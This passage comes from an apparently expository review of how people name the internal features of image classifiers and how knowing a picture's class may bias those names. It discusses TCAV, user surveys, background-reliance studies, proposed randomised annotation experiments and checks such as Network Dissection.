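The average also ignores how many pictures a name comes from. Suppose each of three pictures has a sky map with a weight of 0.3, and two of these maps are misnamed as the steeple. After merging, the summary gives the steeple (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.7. It gives the sky 0.3, which is correct but comes from one picture. These averages add up to 1.0, although the true weights add up to 0.8. A total that is too high doesn't show that a name is wrong, because this can also happen when every name is right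 but some features appear in only a few pictures.

Averaging over all three pictures, with zero where a name is absent, would give 0.7 and 0.1. These averages do add up to 0.8, and the matrix formula applies to them. The sky would look less important than it is, but a researcher who knew the error rate could correct this.

The thesis version of De Santis and Bianchi's work sorts the names by the sum of their scores. They treat their summaries as preliminary because five pictures may not represent a class. Using more pictures would reduce the effect of random errors on the summaries, but not the effect of errors shared across pictures.

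### Testing the names with TCAV

Bianchi and colleagues checked one of their class summaries with Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method from 2017 for measuring whether a chosen concept matters for a class. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", a researcher runs pictures of stripes and random pictures through the network up to a chosen layer. A simple classifier finds the direction in which the layer's values for the striped pictures differ from those for the random ones. For each zebra picture, the program calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's output for "zebra". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which it would. Repeating the test with other random pictures shows whether the score could be due to chance.

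Bianchi and colleagues tested the top five names for "tench" in the last convolutional layer, with 20 to 30 example pictures and 50 random runs. All five names had high, statistically significant scores. "Eye" scored slightly lower than the others despite its high weight. They suggest that an eye raises the score for "tench" but does less to separate tench from other classes with eyes, such as "English springer". "Person" was important by both measures, which they consider a sign of slight overfitting, where the network had learned a peculiarity of its training pictures.

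The result for "person" is encouraging because the players named a person even though a person is not part of a fish. The test could also have shown that something the players named had no influence on the class. But TCAV tests only the concepts that a researcher chooses, and here they came from the names players had already given. If the network also relied on water and all the players called the water "fish", the test would have included no pictures of water.

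TCAV also does not use the highlighted regions. For the church, it would need new photographs of steeples, and "steeple" would probably score high because steeples matter to the network. The score would be just as high if the explanation had wrongly added the sky's weight to the steeple's. The score is a fraction of pictures, not a share of the weight, so it cannot show whether 0.5 or 0.8 is correct.

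The example pictures can also mislead, as Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge for TCAV in general. Most photographs of steeples include sky, so the direction that separates them from random pictures may partly represent sky. In an extreme case, a network that relied only on sky could pass a test for "steeple". A better test for the church would use steeples in front of hills or trees and add pictures of plain sky, even if no player had mentioned sky.

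### What the survey measured

The other check was a survey of 165 people, 71% of whom had a background in artificial intelligence. For each of five methods, they saw four explanations, one from each of four classes, and the pictures were the same for all methods. The five were the full layer-by-layer explanations, a simplified version with only the last layer and one name per map, and three established methods. These were Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, all of which highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most. Participants rated every method on five scales from 1 to 7, including these two:

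| Method | Informativeness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation with names | 5.82 | 5.74 |
| Simplified explanation with names | 5.41 | 5.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.02 | 5.62 |
| SHAP | 4.14 | 4.66 |
| LIME | 4.00 | 4.56 |

The full explanation was significantly more informative than every other method, including the simplified version. On the other four scales, including trustworthiness, neither version with names differed significantly from Grad-CAM.

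People evidently feel that they learn more from an explanation with names, but the survey did not test whether what they learned was true. An explanation that assigns 0.8 to a steeple seems as informative as one that assigns 0.5 to a steeple and 0.3 to the sky. The lower rating for the simplified version suggests that people respond to how much an explanation contains. They could have noticed a name that did not fit its map, but none of the five scales measured accuracy. Repeating the survey with some names deliberately swapped would show whether wrong names lower the ratings.

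### How much classifiers rely on backgrounds

Misnaming a feature map credits its weight to the wrong feature, so the size of the error depends on that weight. If the sky map had a weight of 0.02, calling it a steeple would hardly matter, since the steeple's weight would only rise from 0.50 to 0.52. If the sky map had a weight of 0.3, the same mistake could hide from a reader that the network may fail on a church in front of a forest. How serious the problem is therefore depends on how much classifiers use backgrounds.

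In *Noise or Signal*, an influential early study, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Cutting and pasting can itself confuse a network, so they compared composites whose background came from the object's own class with composites whose background came from a random class. With random-class backgrounds, accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points lower for networks trained only on the nine classes.

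A network trained on the nine classes needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made the network predict the background's class instead. They searched for the worst case, so this figure does not describe ordinary pictures. More accurate networks were better at using backgrounds, but a wrong background also misled them less.

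Newer networks still use backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from ImageNet pictures and used a program to fill the gaps. Six representative networks identified the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. With the object alone on a plain background, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original pictures. The networks therefore depended mostly on the object, but the background helped.

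Bersch and colleagues also pasted objects onto backgrounds from increasingly dissimilar classes. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the most similar and the most dissimilar pairs, and all 35 networks tested showed a decline. They measured similarity by how classifiers represent the classes, and the curves were different when they used word meanings instead. Natural scenes caused most of the interference, but in some human settings accuracy rose as the object became less typical of the scene.

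Networks also seem to share some of these weaknesses. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) uses some classifiers to select a difficult combination of object and background, and finds that it is difficult for others too. If the weaknesses are shared, they probably come more from the training pictures than from any one network, and people could misname similar backgrounds when explaining many networks.

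Removing an object can also distort the measurement. Xiao and colleagues avoided filling gaps with a trained program because the program might, for example, put an insect back on a flower. Bersch and colleagues used such a program under human supervision, so a small part of the 13.3% may come from traces of the objects.

Covering an object with a mask can itself change how a network classifies the background. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026), a network assigned the background of a garden spider picture to "spider web" and a spider-sized area in the middle to "garden spider". When a mask covered the spider, the background changed to "garden spider". The same mask had the same effect on a version of the picture with no spider in it, so the mask was at least partly the cause. Each cell near the mask takes in some of its artificial edge. This was a single picture, and the evidence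 for background use is more convincing for some classes. The network still assigned parts of the background to "basketball" after the ball was gone, often where there were players or a court. An annotator who knows that the class is "basketball" might well call a patch of that court a ball.

Some classifiers depend on backgrounds much more than others. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) examines classifiers built from image generators, which choose the class whose description lets the generator reconstruct the picture with the least error. The error includes every pixel, so a large background can outweigh the object. When the background was removed, such a classifier's accuracy fell to 81.30%, while the baseline classifier's stayed about the same, at 97.14%. A misnamed background would probably matter less in an explanation of the baseline.

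In specialised fields, few annotators can recognise what a region shows. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) cites work in which networks classified cancer pathology images better than chance from background regions alone. For agricultural images, the evidence that networks use the background is mostly indirect, such as plant disease classifiers that do well on laboratory photographs but poorly in the field. Experts would know the right words for such images, but Bianchi and colleagues warn that relying too much on experts may make the network seem more specific than it is. A pathologist who knows the diagnosis might name a subtle sign of disease when the network is responding to the colour of the stain.

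None of these studies measured the weight of the sky in the church picture. They used other networks and mostly other classes, and they measured changes in accuracy, which cannot be converted into weights. If accuracy falls by ten points when the background changes, the change made the answer wrong in about one picture in ten. The background may also have had a large weight in many of the other pictures, where the object was enough for the right answer.

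## Experiments that vary what the annotator knows

No published study appears to have tested the steeple error directly. Such a test would randomly choose which annotators are told a picture's class, then compare the names the two groups give to its highlighted regions. Existing naming studies either give all annotators the same information or let them guess the class. In *Deep Reveal*, every player guesses a class first. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues showed each annotator all the regions of one bird species together, and Oikarinen and colleagues had workers check ready-made descriptions. *ConEx* (2026) collected one- or two-word descriptions from 58 participants, but it compared methods of finding features and did not vary what participants knew.

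Experiments on related tasks give some idea of what such a test might find, and of what could go wrong with it.

### Learning the answer before doing the task

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave workers a blurred picture and a question about it, such as how many players are visible. Workers sharpened the parts that mattered for the answer. Das and colleagues tried three versions of this task, then asked other workers to answer the questions from the partly sharpened pictures.

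| What the first workers had | Accuracy of the second workers |
|---|---|
| Blurred picture | 75.2% |
| Blurred picture and correct answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred picture, correct answer and sharp original | 71.2% |

The second workers reached 80.0% with the untouched original. Knowing the answer kept workers looking, whereas those who didn't know it often stopped too early, for example after finding two of three players. Also seeing the sharp original made the result worse, perhaps because people who can already see everything find it hard to imagine what someone else needs to see.

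The same people can benefit from knowing the answer and do worse when they see the whole picture, so an experiment on naming should vary the two separately. Das and colleagues left out one combination, the sharp original without the answer. They also told workers who knew the answer to sharpen as little as possible, and this instruction may explain part of the 3.5-point gain.

In *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023) compared how often people assign a class to a picture when a program suggests that class and when it suggests nothing. This comes closer to measuring how a class influences a name. The last column of the table gives $\delta$, which they estimated from the same user study.

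| Collection of pictures | Chosen without the suggestion | Chosen with the suggestion | Difference in points | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 73.8% | 78.6% | 4.9 | 10% |
| Turkey | 73.3% | 78.0% | 4.8 | 22% |
| MiceBone | 73.2% | 85.0% | 11.8 | 36% |
| Plankton | 86.2% | 91.9% | 5.7 | 58% |

They found that the chance of accepting a suggestion rises almost in a straight line with the chance $p$ that people would have chosen the class anyway:

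$$A = \delta + (0.99 - \delta)\,p$$

Here $A$ is the chance of acceptance, and $\delta$ is its value for a class that nobody would have chosen unprompted. Schmarje and colleagues note that $\delta$ depends on the collection, and that people accept less likely suggestions when, for instance, the pictures are poor.

The formula also explains why the differences in the table are fairly small. Most suggestions were good ones that people would have chosen without help. For MiceBone, a suggestion with $p$ = 90% gains only about 3 points, but one with $p$ = 10% rises to about 42%. If names behave similarly, an average over all regions would greatly understate the effect on a patch of sky that few people would call a steeple without prompting. The comparison is loose, because the program suggested the very answer that people could choose, whereas the class "church" suggests "steeple" only indirectly.

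The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) examined how ImageNet's pictures had been checked. Annotators were asked whether a picture contained a given class, and they often agreed to classes that were merely similar. For more than 70% of the pictures, annotators accepted some other class at least half as often as they accepted ImageNet's label. An experiment on naming therefore shouldn't ask leading questions such as "Is there a steeple here?"

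### A randomised experiment

The experiment would show the same highlighted regions to different annotators and vary three things:

- Class: the annotator learns the correct class, a wrong class or no class.
- View: the annotator sees a masked picture, or the whole picture with the region marked.
- Question: the annotator answers "What does this region show?" or "What helped you guess?"

These make twelve combinations. A program assigns annotators to them at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in eyesight, vocabulary and patience. Comparing players of *Deep Reveal* who guessed "church" with players who did not would not replace random assignment, because those who guessed "church" are more likely to have already noticed the steeple.

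The question about guessing needs a small change, since someone who knows the class has nothing to guess. A wording that makes sense to every group is "What here would help someone work out the subject?"

For regions that show background, the effect of the class is the difference between two rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{object name} \mid \text{class told}) - P(\text{object name} \mid \text{class withheld})$$

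If 60% of annotators who learn the class give a sky region the name of an object, compared with 40% of those who don't, $\Delta$ is 20 points. Whoever sorts the names into objects and backgrounds should not know which group of annotators wrote each name. The sorting rules also have to be fixed in advance, because an answer like "sky above the church" could count as either.

The experiment also needs regions that do show steeples. Suppose telling annotators the class makes them 20 percentage points more likely to answer "steeple" for regions of sky and 30 points more likely for regions showing hazy steeples. Withholding the class would then prevent 20 wrong names per 100 sky regions but lose 30 correct names per 100 steeple regions. Whether this improves the names overall depends on how many regions of each kind the network highlights.

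$\Delta$ measures the effect of *telling* people the class, which is smaller than the effect of knowing it, because some people who aren't told work it out. Suppose that knowing the picture shows a church raises the rate of object names from 30% to 70%. If half of the annotators who see a mask and no class recognise the church, their group's rate is 50%, and $\Delta$ is 20 points instead of 40. If 95% recognise it when shown the whole picture, the group's rate is 68%, and $\Delta$ is only 2 points. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that class knowledge is harmless when people see the whole picture.

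Asking annotators afterwards to name the class gives an estimate of how many knew it. Dividing $\Delta$ by the share who did not know it recovers the 40 points in both cases, if working out the class affects people in the same way as being told it. For whole pictures, this means dividing by 0.05, which multiplies any random error by 20, so it is more useful to compare whole pictures with masked ones.

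### What a wrong class adds

If annotators who know the correct class write "steeple" more often, the class may have misled them about a patch of sky, or it may have helped them recognise the tip of a real steeple at the patch's edge. Giving annotators a wrong class separates these two effects. Someone who believes that the picture shows a parachute, and calls the wires on a church roof "cords", cannot be recognising something that is there. The rate of such names among these annotators, minus the rate among annotators who were given no class, measures the effect of suggestion alone.

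Giving annotators a wrong class also tests whether the class influences their names or they simply prefer to name objects. If they call the sky "steeple" equally often when they believe the class is "church", when they believe it is "parachute" and when they have no class in mind, they are drawn to the object and the class has little effect.

If an experiment gives annotators a false class, that class has to be believable. Annotators may accept "parachute" for a picture of a church masked to show only a patch of sky, but nobody who sees the whole church will accept it, and people who notice one false class may distrust all the other classes they are given. The results for false classes would therefore come mainly from masked pictures.

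These comparisons help distinguish the earlier explanations for the steeple in the church picture. A larger effect for blurred regions than for clear ones would suggest that annotators misread the region. A higher rate of object names for whole pictures would suggest that they looked outside it. A large difference between the two questions would mean that they saw the sky but reported something else.

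### Asking for the name before the guess

Bianchi and colleagues could reverse the order of guessing and naming in *Deep Reveal* without changing anything else in the game. A player would name what the region shows before committing to a class such as "church", and would then say what helped with the guess. Storing that last answer separately would keep it from affecting the description.

The reversed order keeps players from having to defend an answer they have already given, but they can still form a guess silently. A player who knows that a guess comes next will probably look for one from the start. The order also makes the later guess harder to interpret, because having typed "steeple" gives a player a reason to choose "church".

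A researcher could randomly assign half the players to each order. This version of the experiment is the easiest to run because it needs no false classes or new pictures. It also tests the feature of the game that most plausibly causes the problem.

*ConEx* used two measures that would suit the results. The first is the average similarity of the descriptions that different people give to the same feature. The second is the average similarity between descriptions of *different* features of the same class. If knowing the class makes people write "steeple" for everything near a church, the second measure should rise. Calculating it doesn't require deciding which names are correct, but it could not show which regions had the wrong name.

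### How many answers the experiment needs

An experiment with too few answers will often miss a real effect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting it with a test at the 5% level, which means a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. For two groups with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and an average rate $\bar p$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

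answers. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With rates of 60% and 40%, the top of the fraction is about 3.87 and the bottom is 0.04, so each group needs 97 answers. Rates of 60% and 50% need 388, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. The difference between 70% and 68% in the example of whole pictures would take about 8,400 answers per group.

These figures assume independent answers. But one annotator who likes naming objects will do so again and again, so ten answers from one person carry less information than ten answers from ten people. If each annotator gives $m$ answers, and $r$ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, the required number grows by the factor

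$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

If each annotator gives ten answers and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 185 answers, or 19 annotators. A researcher who ignored this factor and stopped at 97 answers from ten annotators would have only about an even chance of detecting the effect.

Answers about the same picture also resemble each other. Showing both groups the same regions removes much of this problem, because a region that is hard for one group is hard for the other too. But knowing the class may affect the answers a great deal for one church and hardly at all for another, so the experiment would still need a few dozen churches.

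Testing whether the effect is larger in whole pictures than in masked ones requires four groups, each needing about twice as many answers to detect a 20-point difference between the two effects as to detect a single 20-point effect. Collecting 97 answers for each of the twelve combinations would take 1,164 answers, and allowing for annotators who answer more than once and for comparisons between effects raises the total to several thousand. *Deep Reveal* collected almost 10,000 answers, so a study of this size is feasible.

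### Pictures that the network got wrong

The *Deep Reveal* experiment used only correctly classified pictures, so the predicted class always matched the visible subject. The two differ when the network classifies a church under a wide sky as a parachute. An annotator who names the subject will then write "steeple", one who follows the predicted class may write "cords", and one who describes the region will write "sky". The misclassification also makes a wrong name easier to notice, because an explanation that attributes "parachute" to a steeple makes little sense.

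Misclassified pictures also make the deception unnecessary. A researcher can truthfully tell one group that the picture shows a church and another that a program classified it as a parachute. This method also works for whole pictures, where a lie would fail, although knowing the program's answer isn't quite the same as believing that the picture shows a parachute.

In an early experiment, Shen and Huang (2020, *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*) showed Mechanical Turk workers an ImageNet picture with its correct class and told them that an algorithm had mistaken it for something else. The workers then tried to identify the network's wrong answer from five options. The other four were random classes, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Some workers also saw five heatmaps for the picture, made with three methods including Grad-CAM.

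Shen and Huang sorted the errors by likely cause. One type came from scenery or other things that tend to appear with the class, as when the network predicted "shower curtain" for a bathroom without one.

| | With heatmaps | Without heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all errors | 73% | 81% |
| First experiment, errors from scenery | 54% | 75% |
| Second experiment, all errors | 63% | 73% |
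| Second experiment, errors from scenery | 41% | 59% |

The heatmaps made people worse at guessing what the network had predicted, including when a heatmap should have pointed them to the background. Shen and Huang suggest that the heatmaps may have been inaccurate, hard to read, or unreliable when the network fails. Another possibility, which they did not test, is that the five heatmaps drew workers' attention to coloured patches and away from the scene. Without heatmaps, a worker who sees a bathroom can simply choose the option that belongs in one.

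Shen and Huang's two experiments cannot show what effect knowing the class has, because every worker knew the correct class and nobody named a feature. The first experiment used different pictures for its two conditions, and 36 of the 45 workers took part in both. The second used the same 200 pictures for both conditions and different workers for each. These design choices matter because accuracy without heatmaps fell from 81% in the first experiment to 73% in the second, a change as large as the effect Shen and Huang were measuring. The second experiment's comparison is therefore the better evidence, although its 2,000 answers came from only 105 workers and its figures for scenery rest on 18 pictures.

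Those 18 pictures also indicate how much searching a naming experiment would require. Across both experiments, Shen and Huang attributed 45 of 400 errors, or about one in nine, to scenery. A network trained on ten classes as distinct as those of Imagenette may not make enough mistakes to supply the pictures needed. Pictures that a network gets wrong are also often unusual in other ways, such as containing several objects or showing an object from an odd angle, so an effect found on them may differ from the effect on ordinary pictures.

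### Getting the right answer without understanding the feature

Experiments with people can also go wrong when participants succeed for reasons unrelated to the feature. A common test uses no words. In the version from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw reference pictures for a feature map and chose which of two new pictures would also produce a strong response. They were right 92% of the time when the references were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images generated to produce the strongest response. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected by chance.

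In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) suspected that part of such success comes from elimination. The references usually include pictures that produce a strong response and pictures that produce almost none. If the pictures with almost no response all show corn, and one of the two new pictures shows corn, a participant can choose the other one without knowing what the feature is.

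To test this, they took trials from a later study by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues and replaced the strongly responding references with pictures from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 of 50,000. These carry almost no information about the feature, so participants should have scored 50%. Instead, they chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to each other. Borowski and colleagues' baseline could not have revealed this, because it also removed the pictures without a response.

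The correction reverses the order of the two networks. The original study reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own.

The 53.6% for ViT-B/32 is less certain than the reported test implies. It comes from 1,840 trials by 46 participants, 40 each, and Colin and colleagues used a binomial test, which treats all the trials as independent. By the factor given above, a correlation of only about 0.04 between one person's answers would make the result indistinguishable from chance. The 60.0% for ResNet-50, from 62 participants, would remain distinguishable from chance at a much higher correlation.

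Players of *Deep Reveal* can also guess the class by elimination. A player may choose "church" from a short list because the patch clearly shows no fish, dog or golf ball. A correct guess is then weak evidence that the player recognised anything in the region, yet the scoring rule gives more weight to names from players who guessed correctly.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two pictures with two tasks that annotators cannot solve by elimination. They applied the tasks to six vision transformers. Two were trained to predict ImageNet classes, and the other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are foundation models, trained on broad collections of data to serve many purposes. The researchers extracted features with sparse autoencoders and, for each of 559 pictures, chose the three that mattered most for the prediction.

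Participants learned about a feature from a synthetic image, nine photographs that produced a strong response in it, and heatmaps of those photographs. In the clicking task, they saw a new picture and clicked where they expected the feature to respond. A click scored 50 where the response was average and 100 where it was strongest. In the description task, they wrote one short sentence about the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

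About 440 people took part, recruited through the platform Prolific. Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed checks on practice trials, attention and speed. They scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the average similarity, measured with CLIP, between a description and a small crop from each of the nine photographs, showing where the feature's response was strongest. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

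| Network | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on classes | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on classes | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People understood the features of ViT-B better than those of the four foundation models, all of similar size. How well a network classified or segmented pictures did not predict how well people understood its features. Colin and colleagues think the foundation models may have developed features that work well but do not match human categories. It is also possible that a network trained on class labels has more features that correspond to whole objects, in which case people who tend to name the object would be right more often without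 looking any more closely. The study wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last in clicking and agreement and second to last in plausibility. Across the study, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). Asking players of *Deep Reveal* how sure they are would therefore be a poor way to find the wrong names, since a player who is sure the image shows a church may be just as sure of "steeple" as the name for a feature, even when that name is wrong. A randomised experiment should still record confidence, because telling people the class might make them surer without making them more accurate.

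### Focal features

The best predictor of understanding was how concentrated a feature's response is. Colin and colleagues measured this on the heatmaps with a formula that gives 0 for a response spread evenly over the picture and 1 for a response in a single pixel:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels, $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the values, and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If $k$ pixels respond equally and the rest not at all, $\lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2$ is $\sqrt{k}$. In a picture of 100 pixels, a steeple tip of 4 pixels gives (10 − 2) / 9 = 0.89, while a sky of 50 pixels gives 0.33.

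Averaged for each network, this number correlated with the clicking score (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). Colin and colleagues explain that people have something definite to look at when a response is focal, but have to guess what the highlighted areas have in common when it is diffuse. This fits the suggestion that annotators leave out some backgrounds because they are too diffuse to name.

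These correlations rest on six networks, which differ in many other ways. For example, networks that group things into broad categories as people do also scored higher, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six networks are too few to separate the effects of such properties. The crops could also contribute, because a crop of 96 by 96 pixels can contain all of a focal feature but only part of a diffuse one, which may lower the plausibility of a good description. Crop size can't explain the correlation with clicking, which involves no crops.

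### Can a plausibility score tell the region from the object?

Nobody told the participants in this study the class, but like annotators who see a whole picture, they could easily tell the subject from nine photographs of stingrays. The instructions warned them that the elements to be described were not necessarily about the main object. Everyone read this warning, so the study can't show whether it helped. Leaving it out for half the participants would be an easy addition to the randomised experiment.

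Colin and colleagues give one example in which the plausibility score distinguishes annotators who described the region from those who named the object. For a feature that responds to the eyes of stingrays, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both score 0.312 when CLIP is given the whole photographs. When it is given only the crops, "stingray" falls to 0.261 and "stingray's bulging eyes" to 0.290, so the description of the region scores higher.

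Across all descriptions, the median scores of the six networks changed by at most 0.006 between crops and whole pictures. Colin and colleagues count this as a sign that their results are robust, and for ranking networks it is. But it is a drawback for checking names, because a score that depended strongly on whether a description fits the region or only the picture around it should change more when whole pictures replace crops. We also can't tell from the medians alone whether opposite changes cancelled out, with whole pictures raising the scores of object names and lowering those of region descriptions.

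The differences are small. In the stingray example, describing the region instead of the object raises the score on the crops by 0.029, more than the 0.021 gap between the best and worst networks. If people name objects more often for some networks than for others, this could explain part of the ranking.

The sky over the church would be a harder test than the stingray, because "sky" doesn't name the object in the picture as "stingray's bulging eyes" does. A 96-pixel crop from a picture 224 pixels wide covers about 18% of its area, enough to include the tip of a steeple next to the sky. CLIP might then score "steeple" at least as high as "sky". Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other models that compare pictures with text, and the other models' scores correlated with CLIP's at roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The scores are therefore less likely to reflect a peculiarity of CLIP, but all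 these models may have learned a bias toward objects from captions.

Separate scores for "sky" and "steeple" on the same region, taken once with the steeple visible and once with it covered, would be more informative than a single plausibility score. If "steeple" scores higher than "sky" only when the steeple is visible, the score depended on seeing the object. Colin and colleagues describe plausibility as a practical proxy that cannot establish whether a description captures the feature.

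## Checking names against the image and the network

Comparing annotators who know a picture's class with annotators who don't can show that class knowledge changes the names they give features, but not which names are right. Finding out which are right requires comparing the names with the picture or with the network's behaviour. There are at least four ways to do this.

| Check | What goes in | What the researcher computes | What it can detect |
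|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel annotations | A highlighted region and outlines of everything in the picture | The share of the region that each thing covers | Wrong and missing names, for things that have an outline |
| New pictures | Pictures that match the name and pictures that don't | How often each kind activates the feature | Wrong names, and sometimes a hint that one is missing |
| Edited pictures | The same picture with and without the sky or the steeple | The change in the feature's response and in the class score | Wrong and missing names, for things that somebody thinks of editing |
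| Planted cues | A network whose cue the researcher chose in advance | How often the names include that cue | Wrong and missing names, but only for that network |

### Outlining what is in the region

Suppose hand-drawn outlines show that 70% of the pixels in a highlighted region are sky, 20% are steeple and 10% are roof. If the only name given is "steeple", it describes a fifth of the region and omits the sky, which fills most of it.

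Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, use such outlines to name a network's filters automatically. Their collection of pictures, Broden, has annotations for more than a thousand scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each filter, the program finds the level that only the top 0.5% of its values exceed, counted over all positions in all pictures. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the annotations, marks the pixels above that level, and compares them with the pixels annotated as a given thing:

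$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of marked pixels for filter $k$ in picture $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels annotated as thing $c$. The top of the fraction counts pixels in both sets, and the bottom counts pixels in at least one. This ratio, called intersection over union, runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Bau and colleagues count a filter as a detector if its highest score exceeds 0.04, and they name it only after the thing with that score.

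This formula can give a misleading answer for a single region. Suppose the sky covers 20,000 pixels of the whole church picture and the steeple 1,500. The overlap is then 3,500 / 21,500 = 0.16 for sky and 1,000 / 5,500 = 0.18 for steeple. "Steeple" scores higher although the region is mostly sky, because most of the sky lies outside the region. The share of the region is better for naming a single region, while the overlap is meant for testing whether a filter picks out a kind of thing throughout a collection.

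Even there, large backgrounds are at a disadvantage. If sky made up 15% of the pixels compared and a filter's marked pixels made up 0.5%, all of them sky, the overlap would be 0.005 / 0.15 = 0.033. The filter would miss the cutoff even though it responded strongly only to sky.

Bau and colleagues also showed people 15 pictures per filter, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. They included only filters with a human-written name that people had already accepted. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the program's names and 91% of the human-written names. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82% respectively, partly because Broden has few words for what early filters respond to. The program also cannot identify anything that nobody annotated.

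Researchers can also use outlines to estimate the error rates in the naming matrix. They could collect 200 regions that are at least 60% sky and count the top name given to each. If 120 are named "steeple" and 80 "sky", the matrix row for sky is 60% "steeple" and 40% "sky". If the regions are independent, the true share of "sky" is probably between 33% and 47%. In the earlier example, the average weight for sky in the explanations was 0.12, and dividing it by these rates gives a corrected weight between 0.26 and 0.36. The real range is wider because several regions may come from the same church. The rows for steeples and crosses need their own sets of regions.

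The 60% limit is arbitrary. It puts the region with 70% sky in the row for sky, so the answer "steeple" counts as an error. Another rule would add 0.7 of a region to the row for sky and 0.2 to the row for steeples, which would make that answer partly right. If the two rules, or limits of 60% and 90%, give very different matrices, too many regions are mixed for the correction to be reliable.

The work is manageable for *Deep Reveal* because its 1,954 cluster maps come from only 50 pictures, and each picture would need one set of outlines for all its maps.

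### Trying the name on new pictures

If a feature detects steeples, new pictures of steeples should activate it and pictures without steeples should not. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) tested names this way in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*. Their network recognised ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. They studied 64 neurons in a layer near the output. Each neuron produces one number for the whole picture, so there is no region to highlight.

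A program chose the names. For each neuron, it compared the objects annotated in pictures that activated the neuron most strongly with those in pictures that activated it weakly. It searched about two million Wikipedia categories for a description that fitted the first group but not the second. This keeps an annotator's guess about the class out of the names, but the program can only name things that somebody has annotated.

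Dalal and colleagues entered each name into Google Images and downloaded up to 200 pictures. They used 80% of the pictures to decide whether to confirm the name and the rest for a statistical test. They confirmed a name if at least 80% of its pictures activated the neuron. They used pictures found with the other names as non-matching examples.

| Name | Matching pictures that activated the neuron | Non-matching pictures that did |
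|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| building | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| dishcloth and toaster | 16.0% | 39.1% |

Of the 20 neurons with confirmed names, all but the one named "building" responded significantly more strongly to pictures that matched their names in the statistical test.

The paper says that a neuron had to reach 80% of its maximum response to count as activated, but its figures contradict this. For "crosswalk", 80% of the maximum is 8.72. The paper reports that 43 of the 47 test pictures reached that level, which would make the average response at least 8.0, but it gives an average of 4.17. A later study by the same group lists the same percentages under "any response above zero". *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), a revised version, says only that the neuron activates. The test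 was therefore much easier to pass than the 80% threshold suggests.

The revised version applied the same test to names from other programs. It validated 19 different names from the original method, 12 from the language model GPT-4 and 5 from CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match neurons with common English words. Dalal and colleagues note that CLIP-Dissect can return "zebra" where "stripe" would be right. An annotator who names the subject instead of the region makes a similar mistake.

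### Names that are too narrow or too broad

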